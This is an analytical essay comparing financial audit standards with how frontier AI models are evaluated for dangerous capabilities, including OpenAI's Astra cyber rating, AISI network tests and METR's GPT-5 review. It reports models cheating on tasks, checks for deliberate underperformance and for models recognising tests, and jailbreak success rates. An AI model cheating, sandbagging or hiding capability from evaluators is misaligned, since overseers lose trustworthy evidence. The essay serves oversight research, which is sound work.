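# Where the auditing analogy breaks for AI evaluation without accepted criteria

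## What do auditors check against, and what protects their judgement?

In a financial audit, an accountant from outside a company examines the accounts its managers have drawn up. The auditor gathers evidence about them, then gives shareholders, lenders and other readers an opinion on whether the accounts follow a published set of accounting rules. Most of those readers will never see the company's books, so they rely on the auditor's opinion. They have reason to do so only if the auditor is competent and independent of the managers.

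Proposals for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from financial auditing. An outside person or body (the evaluator) assesses the models or safety practices of the company that builds the models (the developer), much as an auditor examines accounts. The comparison relies on assumptions that accountants rarely spell out because they settled them long ago. Auditors work with two layers of standards, and their ethics code was written for people who have both. AI evaluators do not yet have an agreed version of either layer.

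### Two layers of standards

The first layer is the accounting framework, which determines what correct accounts look like. Companies in many countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and American companies use generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Suppose a bakery pays £50,000 for an oven that should last ten years. The accounting framework determines whether the bakery deducts the whole cost from this year's profit or spreads it over the oven's life.

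Auditing standards, the second layer, set out how an auditor determines whether the bakery followed the framework. They cover how to plan the work, how much evidence is enough, how large an error has to be before it matters, and what the final report must contain. They don't cover how to account for an oven. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes one such set, the International Standards on Auditing.

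Both layers appear in the definition of an audit engagement in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the ethics code that the professional body ACCA applies to its members. The code defines an audit engagement as one in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether financial statements follow "an applicable financial reporting framework", and it cites work under the International Standards on Auditing as an example. Management is responsible for preparing the statements and choosing accounting policies within the framework. Today's auditor works with accounting rules that already exist.

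This division makes it easier to tell what a dispute is about. A shareholder who thinks a profit figure is misleading can ask whether the accounting rule is bad, whether the company misapplied it, or whether the auditor missed the misapplication. Each complaint goes to a different party. An auditor who privately thinks a rule is foolish still has to judge the accounts by it.

### The wider family of assurance work

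An audit is one kind of what accountants call an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner judges a subject against criteria and reports a conclusion for other people to rely on. The IAASB's general standard for subjects other than historical financial information is ISAE 3000 (Revised). National bodies adopt it, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015) is the international text with a short local preface. The standard's examples include a company's sustainability report, a statement that an organisation has complied with a law, and a claim about value for money.

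The professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, in older guidance entitled ICAEW's *Structuring Assurance Engagements*, lists five elements that any such engagement needs:

- a relationship between three parties, namely the party responsible for the subject, the practitioner, and the intended users of the report
- an appropriate subject matter
- suitable criteria
- sufficient appropriate evidence
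- a written report

With these in place, a practitioner can give assurance on almost any subject, even a new one, as long as people can identify it and measure it consistently against the criteria.

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the level of a full audit, leads to a positive opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and leads to a weaker statement, roughly that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material error. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other, so a practitioner who lacks suitable criteria cannot offer limited assurance instead.

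### What makes criteria suitable

Criteria are the benchmarks against which a practitioner or someone else measures the subject. ICAEW notes in its current online guidance that the criteria for accounts may be IFRS. Without suitable criteria, "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding", according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text. The standard illustrates this with customer satisfaction. One assessor might count the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first sale. A business could do well on one measure and badly on the other without either assessor having made a mistake.

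A misstatement is also defined in terms of criteria, as a difference between the information being examined and what properly applying the criteria would have produced. Without criteria, an auditor therefore has nothing to compare the information with and cannot identify a misstatement.

Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- Relevance: they lead to information that helps the intended users make decisions.
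- Completeness: that information omits no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they lead to information free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand the result.

Auditors use professional judgement to decide how much weight each characteristic deserves, and the weight varies with the audience. Criteria that suit a regulator may not suit the general public. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as suitable criteria. ICAEW suggests testing a rule that may be too loose by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under it. If they could, management probably needs to state more specifically how it has applied the rule before anyone can give assurance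 against it. In ICAEW's view, even a standard as well known as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard on managing information security, is not suitable on its own, and someone must first turn it into control objectives specific to the organisation.

Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and that the intended users will have access to them. If these preconditions are not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. In that case, the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000. A practitioner who discovers the problem after accepting the engagement must consider withdrawing. One who continues must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion, or disclaim any conclusion.

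As a middle course, a practitioner who has suitable criteria for only one aspect of a subject may report on that aspect, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. ICAEW describes an asset manager that wanted assurance on its compliance with the UK Stewardship Code, a set of seven principles for institutional investors. The practitioner and the manager found only four of the principles fit for objective evaluation, so the report covered those.

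### Established criteria and specially developed ones

Accountants call criteria "established" if law or regulation prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent due process. A practitioner may presume that established criteria are suitable, provided they meet the users' information needs and nothing indicates otherwise. This is why an auditor does not begin each audit by asking whether IFRS is neutral or complete.

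The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text also allows for criteria from scholarly journals, from groups that follow no transparent process, and from firms that sell them as a proprietary product, as well as criteria designed for one particular engagement. These criteria are not presumed suitable, so the practitioner has to assess them. Specially developed criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the intended users. It is "desirable" for the users, or whoever commissioned the work, to acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. If nobody has done so, the practitioner may need to examine the criteria more closely and disclose more about them. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must alert readers that the information may not suit other purposes.

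Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner also considers whether it has a rational purpose. That depends partly on who chose the criteria and on how far personal judgement or bias could affect the result. It counts in the engagement's favour if the people who will use the report chose the criteria or had a hand in choosing them.

So practitioners can still provide assurance on a subject that lacks established criteria, but only if suitable criteria are available. Judging whether criteria are suitable involves a good deal of discretion, and the practitioner exercises most of it.

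### Measuring and checking

Assurance engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, another party measures the subject against the criteria and the practitioner checks the result. For example, a company might calculate its greenhouse gas emissions under a published protocol, then hire a practitioner to say whether the reported total is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner would calculate the emissions and report the total. Financial audits follow the attestation pattern, since management produces the figures and the auditor tests them.

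The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements. Practitioners may also apply the standard to direct engagements, adapting it to the circumstances. The difference matters because in a direct engagement the practitioner has no earlier measurement by someone else to test.

Even in a direct engagement, however, the practitioner does not take over the criteria. The emissions protocol is the same whoever does the calculations. Similarly, an evaluator who runs its own tests on an AI model has so far taken on only the measuring, not the separate job of deciding what standard the model should meet.

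### The ethics code

ISAE 3000 rests on the premise that practitioners follow the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, or rules at least as demanding. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the Code, says that more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to it, including 18 of the G20 economies. ACCA requires its members to follow the 2025 edition. Parts of it will change on 15 December 2026, mainly those on using outside experts and on sustainability reporting.

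Part 1 of the Code contains five fundamental principles (integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour) and a conceptual framework for protecting them. IESBA (2026) calls this "the foundational block", which applies equally to every professional service. Part 4A adds independence rules for audits and reviews of financial statements. Part 4B adds them for other assurance work, and IESBA has revised it to match the terms and concepts of ISAE 3000, as IESBA's *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains. Part 5, the newest, covers assurance on sustainability information. IESBA's *Technical Overview* (2025) presents it as a global baseline for practitioners, whether or not they are accountants.

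The Code divides independence into independence of mind and independence in appearance. Accountants have independence of mind when no influence compromises their judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a sensible observer to think the accountant's judgement was compromised, so even an honest auditor can lack it.

The method focuses on threats, which are circumstances that could compromise, or appear to compromise, the accountant's objectivity. ACCA's text of the Code sorts them into five categories. The definitions below paraphrase the Code, and the examples are typical of audit work.

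| Threat | What might happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences the accountant's judgement or behaviour | The auditor owns shares in the client |
| Self-review | The accountant fails to assess properly an earlier judgement, the accountant's own or a colleague's, on which the present work relies | The firm audits accounts that contain its own valuation |
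| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The firm argues the client's tax case before a tribunal |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work | One partner leads the same audit for many years |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The client threatens to change auditors over a disputed accounting treatment |

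One circumstance can create several threats. The Code sets hard limits for some of them. For example, a partner who has led the audit of a listed company for seven years must then stay off that engagement for five years.

Accountants applying the framework identify threats, evaluate whether each is at an acceptable level, and address any that is not. They can eliminate the circumstance behind a threat, for instance by selling the shares. They can also apply safeguards, which are actions that reduce the threat to an acceptable level, such as having an uninvolved colleague review the work. If neither works, they must decline the work or stop it. If new facts emerge later, they must evaluate the threat again.

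Under the Code, a threat is acceptable if the accountant, after applying the "reasonable and informed third party" test, would probably judge that the work still meets the five principles. The accountant considers whether an imaginary third party, weighing all the facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know, would probably reach the same conclusions. The third party need not be an accountant, but must have enough knowledge and experience to judge the accountant's conclusions impartially.

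The auditor carries out this test in their own head, which is an obvious weakness. Outside institutions partly make up for this. The factors that the Code lists as affecting the level of a threat include professional training requirements, effective complaints systems, and monitoring and discipline by professional bodies or regulators. An accountant who misjudges what the imaginary observer would think may have to explain that judgement to a professional body or regulator.

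### The bar on managing the client

A firm may not assume management responsibilities for a company whose accounts it audits, whatever safeguards are in place. These responsibilities include setting the company's policies and strategic direction, authorising its transactions, deciding which recommendations it should carry out, and taking responsibility for its internal controls. An auditor who did these things would be auditing its own decisions and would come to share management's interests and outlook.

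For other assurance work, Part 4B bars a firm only from taking on management responsibilities related to the subject of the engagement and, in an attestation engagement, to the information the firm is checking. A firm that gives assurance on a company's emissions figures could in principle take on a management task elsewhere in the company, but not one that touches emissions.

Advice is different, as long as management makes the decisions. The client has to put a suitably skilled person in charge, oversee the work, judge whether its results are adequate, and accept responsibility for what follows. The adviser may well know more than the client. The Code requires the client's representative to understand the aims, nature and results of the work, but not to be able to redo it.

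### A firm audits its own valuation

Suppose a private company asks its audit firm to value a warehouse it owns, and the firm's figure, £6 million, goes into the balance sheet. The same firm must then give an opinion on that balance sheet.

To identify the threat, the firm checks whether the result of the valuation will form part of the accounts or affect them, and whether the audit team will evaluate or rely on judgements the firm made in producing it. Both are true here, so there is a self-review threat. There may also be an advocacy threat if the firm ends up defending the figure on the company's behalf.

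The firm evaluates the threat by considering, among other things, how far law, precedent or established practice supports the valuation method, how much the client took part in choosing the method and making the main judgements, how subjective the valuation is, and whether it materially affects the accounts. Six million pounds is material for a company of this size. But if a dozen similar warehouses nearby have sold this year, and valuers have a generally accepted way of working from such sales, the valuation is only modestly subjective.

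The firm can therefore use safeguards. It can have people outside the audit team do the valuation, and it can ask a suitable person who took no part in the valuation to review the audit work. It then applies the third-party test again to reach an overall conclusion on whether these safeguards are enough.

The answer changes if the company's main asset is a patent on an untried drug, whose value depends on forecasts of trials, prices and competitors many years ahead. That valuation is both highly subjective and material, so the firm may not provide it to a company it audits. The rule is stricter if the client is a listed company or another "public interest entity", a class that includes banks and insurers. The firm may not provide even the warehouse valuation to such a client, whatever the sum, because IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce a self-review threat of this kind to an acceptable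 level.

If a firm valued the drug patent before anyone asked it to be the auditor, it must work out whether that earlier service threatens its independence. One possible safeguard is to have a different firm redo the valuation thoroughly enough to take responsibility for it. If the company is listed, the firm may accept the appointment only if the service ends before the audit begins, the firm addresses the threats, and a reasonable and informed third party would regard them as gone or acceptably low.

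If the valuation had been part of an assurance engagement that did not cover the accounts, Part 4B would have left more to judgement. One of its examples of a self-review threat is a valuation that the firm prepared and then reported on. Separate staff and an uninvolved reviewer are again possible safeguards. If these are not enough, the firm has to change the scope of the service or give up either the service or the assurance engagement. If the report goes to a regulator, IESBA encourages the firm to tell the regulator about the threat and what it did to address it.

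The warehouse differs from the patent in having an accepted valuation method. Under ACCA's text of the Code, a valuation is unlikely to be very subjective when law or regulation fixes the assumptions, or when the techniques follow generally accepted standards. Two or more valuers would then be unlikely to reach materially different results, which is close to what ISAE 3000 means by reliable criteria. The rules on tax advice are similar, in that advice creates no self-review threat if it follows an established practice that the tax authority has not challenged. The ethics code thus relies on accepted standards when it grades a threat. The fewer such standards there are, the more serious the self-review threat becomes and the sooner the firm runs out of safeguards.

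## How much do AI evaluators agree on thresholds, methods and reporting?

A firm can value a warehouse without inventing a method because valuers have already agreed on one. An evaluator testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities needs similar agreement on three things. The first is a threshold, the level of a capability or risk at which a stated consequence is meant to follow. The second is a measure, a test and scoring rule whose result can be compared with the threshold. The third is a report format that the people relying on the work know how to read.

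As of late 2026, developers set their own thresholds and evaluators mostly choose their own measures. Evaluators agree most on methods, for which a group of government institutes issued common guidance in July 2026. That guidance omits most of the kinds of test used for the most serious rating a developer has given one of its models.

### Thresholds that developers write

Developers publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A framework typically describes a dangerous capability and the protections the company intends to have in place once a model acquires it. An accountant would class these thresholds as specially developed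 criteria and could not presume them suitable.

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic differ sharply on computer hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, and for cybersecurity OpenAI has set a threshold it calls "Critical". A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, both during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

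- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

"Hardened" means that the owners have deliberately strengthened the system's defences.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no equivalent threshold for hacking. Its table of thresholds has two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one on automated research. Anthropic says the policy does not cover every risk the company considers important, so the omission does not prove neglect. But an evaluator who ran the same hacking test on both companies' best models could compare only OpenAI's result with a published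 threshold.

Anthropic has tried to define the terms in the thresholds it does set. A model meets the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that "small number" might mean hundreds, that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the harm would be on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

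Anthropic's thresholds describe much of what the company fears, but not how anyone would test for it. Anthropic admits it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also accepts that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In ISAE 3000's terms, Anthropic is in effect conceding that its thresholds are not yet reliable, because different evaluators could reach different results when applying them.

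OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has a similar weakness, because OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

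The evidence was strong. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also ran several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It then reached its verdict on the evidence as a whole, without stating a rule for turning these results into a rating. Another evaluator with the same results could reasonably question whether one browser and one operating system come close to "many" systems.

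OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests, known tricks for getting forbidden hacking help from a model failed 91.5% of the time against Astra and 59% of the time against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 framework, had already argued that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

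Developers who write their own thresholds do not always apply them leniently. OpenAI's rating of Astra went against its short-term commercial interest, because the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The difficulty for an outsider is that the developer writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

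In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both that revision and an update to the threshold for automating AI research. The revisions may well be improvements, and the public log lets readers compare the versions. Still, a company that could amend its own accounting rules from one year to the next would put its auditor in a difficult position, even if the amendments were good.

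Government evaluators also have to work with developers' thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke in on every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. It said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold.

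In this case AISI, a government body, supplied the measure, and OpenAI, a developer, supplied the threshold. OpenAI had not tied either of its conditions to Zero Energy or any other test, so AISI had to judge how the result applied to them. The test fits the second condition fairly well, because AISI had not planted a way in and the models had to find their own. The result is weaker evidence on the first condition, which concerns many real systems.

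### Does the test measure the right thing?

With a more precise threshold, evaluators would still have to choose a measure, and two reasonable measures can produce different results, as in ISAE 3000's example of customer satisfaction.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The "construct" is something that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at mathematical reasoning. For example, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network meant to test attacks on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). The model failed to complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections of the network, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

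One remedy is to score the parts of a skill separately, or at least to stop one part from obscuring another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

The guidance distinguishes construct validity from external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the test. The simulated networks have a known gap in external validity. AISI has noted that its networks lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. A model that breaks into such a network has shown real skill, but a company with a security team on duty might have stopped it.

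### Why one model gets different scores

Two evaluators who agree on the test can still get different scores because they run it differently. For example, they may set different computing budgets, which are often expressed in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. A failure at 100 million tokens therefore does not show that the model would fail with more.

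The Zero Energy results show how much a cap could matter. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. If AISI had stopped every run at $100 and the model had worked the same way, at least half of the runs would have failed. OpenAI's threshold does not include a budget, and a criminal gang or a foreign state could afford far more than $168.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, the model scores 20% if the evaluator counts single attempts and about 89% if one success in ten attempts counts as solving the task. Both figures are correct, but the 89% figure is more useful to someone worried about attackers who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to someone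 who needs the model to work every time.

Evaluators also choose how to word their prompts. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and testing with a poor prompt shows little about what a model could do with a good one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its policy and acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

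The opposite mistake is to keep adjusting the prompt until the score on those particular questions looks impressive. To prevent this, the network suggests that evaluators divide their test items into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% to be kept unseen until the final run.

Access and tools also change the result. OpenAI's published scores for Astra on one hacking benchmark came from a version with special access for security work, and the company noted that the scores did not describe the default product. Results can even vary by hosting company, because hosts sometimes compress a model or let it read less text at once.

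Choosing different tasks can move the score further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluator's results on several suites of hacking tasks. One suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. Another, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can carry out an attack from planning to completion.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
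| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On a third suite of smaller, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once, so it succeeded on about nine-tenths of one set of tasks and none of another. All the non-zero rows show that it was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be enough for comparing the two models. To set a threshold, someone also has to decide which row counts and what percentage is too high. The difficulty labels are not a safe guide either. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and the older model's score rose slightly from Easy to Hard, although differences that small may be chance.

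### A scattered literature on AI audits

Research on AI auditing shows the same lack of agreement on a larger scale. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits of "system integration", meaning how an AI model works with the rest of a product, its surroundings and other AI systems. The review began with 4,259 documents, mostly from searches of six databases in November 2024, and kept 58 that were about auditing and looked beyond the model itself.

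Those 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins, aimed at 33 qualities. The most common qualities were technical performance, in 69% of documents, and transparency, in 57%. The average document covered seven qualities, and one listed 18. Some of these were umbrella terms. In one document, "trust" covered fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security, so two audits of "trust" might have very little in common.

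The reviewers also found problems with construct validity. For example, some documents treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. In one, researchers set out to audit systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the model.

Fewer than 5% of the 58 documents, or two at most, referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly two-thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and Davis and colleagues concluded that they were closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

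The review is only indirect evidence about how frontier models are tested. Its searches predate Claude Mythos Preview and both Astra models, healthcare was the most common application, and general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together made up less than a third of the documents. The reviewers excluded benchmarks unless their authors mentioned auditing. But these limits do not easily explain the low figure for standards, because the authors included in the review had chosen to describe their work in auditing terms.

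### What evaluators record and report

The network's guidance is the closest thing evaluators have to an international auditing standard, but they don't have to follow it. It is the network's first such document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and it builds on draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST.

Much of it concerns record-keeping. The network asks evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure and why the chosen test measures it. They should then record:

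- the exact version of the model and which company hosted it
- the version of the test code, the prompts and the scoring settings
- how much reasoning effort the model could use and how many attempts it had
- whether its safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- what they tried and discarded before settling on the final set-up

Evaluators should keep full logs, report the uncertainty in their results, and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested. These records give a second evaluator who gets a different score a good chance of finding out why, but they don't determine which of the two scores to compare with a threshold.

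The guidance also has a narrow scope. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers, and it is written for people using existing tests. It excludes tests of safeguards, assessments that need specialist expertise, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. It therefore doesn't cover the expert-led attacks and safeguard tests that OpenAI relied on to argue that Astra was both "Critical" and safe to release, or AISI's Zero Energy, which tests agents. The network says that many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and its members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

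It also leaves out the interpretation of results. That would be a strange omission for an auditor, because readers of an audit report want to know above all what the auditor concluded. They can also tell from the standard wordings for reasonable and limited assurance how much work lies behind the conclusion. AISI said that its results "support" a rating, but "support" is not a term with an agreed meaning.

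The European Union has gone a little further towards requirements. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. As the network notes, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be sound within the test, hold outside it, and come out the same when others repeat the work. This is close to ISAE 3000's reliability requirement. But an evaluation could have all three properties without establishing what score should count as dangerous.

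Unlike accountants, evaluators also have a reason to withhold information. ISAE 3000 requires that the intended users have access to the criteria, and an accounting rule can still be used to judge accounts after it is published. But the network advises that keeping test questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. This occurs when a model has seen the test material in training and scores higher than it otherwise would, which can make the test useless.

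According to AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators would be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or hacking and successful ways of defeating safeguards. Readers could judge whether the approach made sense but would have to trust the evaluator about the individual questions.

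There is no common template for the final report, so developers have drawn up their own. Anthropic's is among the more detailed. Under its policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the threats it considered, the evidence on each model, the protections in place, the risk that remains and whether the benefits justify it. It has also specified what an outside reviewer of a Risk Report should cover:

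- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- where the reviewer disagrees with its main claims
- what would reduce the risks further

The reviewer must also comment on whether Anthropic was right to withhold the information it did, and publishes the findings. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

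These are sensible questions, and candid answers could tell the public a lot, but the developer chose them, and none requires the reviewer to reach a conclusion in a standard form. Research on AI audits is no more uniform. Davis and colleagues found nine kinds of output in their 58 documents, and only about a third of the documents included a pass, a fail or a similar category.

### The case against agreeing early

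Some of this disagreement may be useful while the tests are still poor. If evaluators, regulators and developers all adopted one test now, they might struggle to abandon it once it stopped working, because contracts, laws and years of comparable scores would depend on it.

Tests of AI models stop working quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the score was contaminated, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. By then, an official standard based on ExploitBench could not have distinguished Astra from any stronger model, and it would have tested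 known flaws when unknown ones posed the more serious danger.

An agreed test might also be the wrong one from the start. The network warns that automated grading can push evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. A committee looking for a test that ten governments can run cheaply and identically would feel the same pressure. Anthropic gives a related reason for leaving its own policy open. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, rather than a particular test result, so that assessment methods can change as knowledge improves.

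This is a good argument against fixing a particular test for long, but a much weaker one against agreeing on procedures. The advice to keep the final test items unseen, report the computing budget and record discarded attempts will outlast any one benchmark, and the network was able to agree on it while the tests themselves were changing. Accounting standards change too, but auditors can cope because the standard-setter, rather than the company or its auditor, decides when a new rule takes effect.

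A threshold defined in terms of harm, such as a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, can stay the same while the tests change. But each time a new test replaces an old one, someone has to decide what result would mean the threshold has been crossed. For now, either the developer or an evaluator it has given access makes that decision.

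## Who decided what counted as passing in two METR evaluations?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It decided for itself which dangers to consider, how to test for them and what results would be worrying. In November 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, checking how Anthropic had applied its own threshold. An accountant would see the review as close to an attestation engagement, because Anthropic had measured first. The GPT-5 evaluation went further than a direct engagement, because METR supplied the criteria as well as the measurements.

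### GPT-5 and METR's own levels

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. METR's conclusions were about the reasoning model, GPT-5-Thinking, and models that OpenAI might soon build from it.

METR chose which dangers to assess. It asked whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, whether it could keep itself running and spread outside its developer's control (which METR calls rogue replication), and whether it could sabotage AI development or mislead the people testing it. OpenAI's own framework also had thresholds, but METR did not apply them.

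METR's main measure was the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had introduced earlier that year. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a skilled person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

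P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model itself may finish them in minutes.

GPT-5's 50% horizon, the length of task it completed half the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko pointed out at the time. The two figures imply a success curve with a *β* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete roughly 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 9% of tasks that take 40 hours.

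In its report on GPT-5, METR named two scores that would have concerned it much more: a 50% horizon above 40 hours on typical software and machine-learning research tasks, and an 80% horizon above eight hours on tasks that demand a lot of background knowledge. Each was more than 17 times GPT-5's score. Even the top of METR's uncertainty range for GPT-5's 50% horizon was only about four and a half hours.

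These levels rest on a judgement about how research gets done. Forty hours is a working week, and a model that usually fails at week-long jobs leaves people with most of the work on any large project, which makes a tenfold speed-up hard to imagine. But time-horizon data can't show that the right level is 40 hours rather than 20 or 80. The choice made no difference for GPT-5, whose scores would have been too low even if METR had set both levels a quarter as high, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 30 hours.

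A low score is also reassuring only if the model was trying. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks, and it helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" of questions also made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring was misleading.

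METR concluded that GPT-5 and small improvements on it were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways. It extended that conclusion to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the model.

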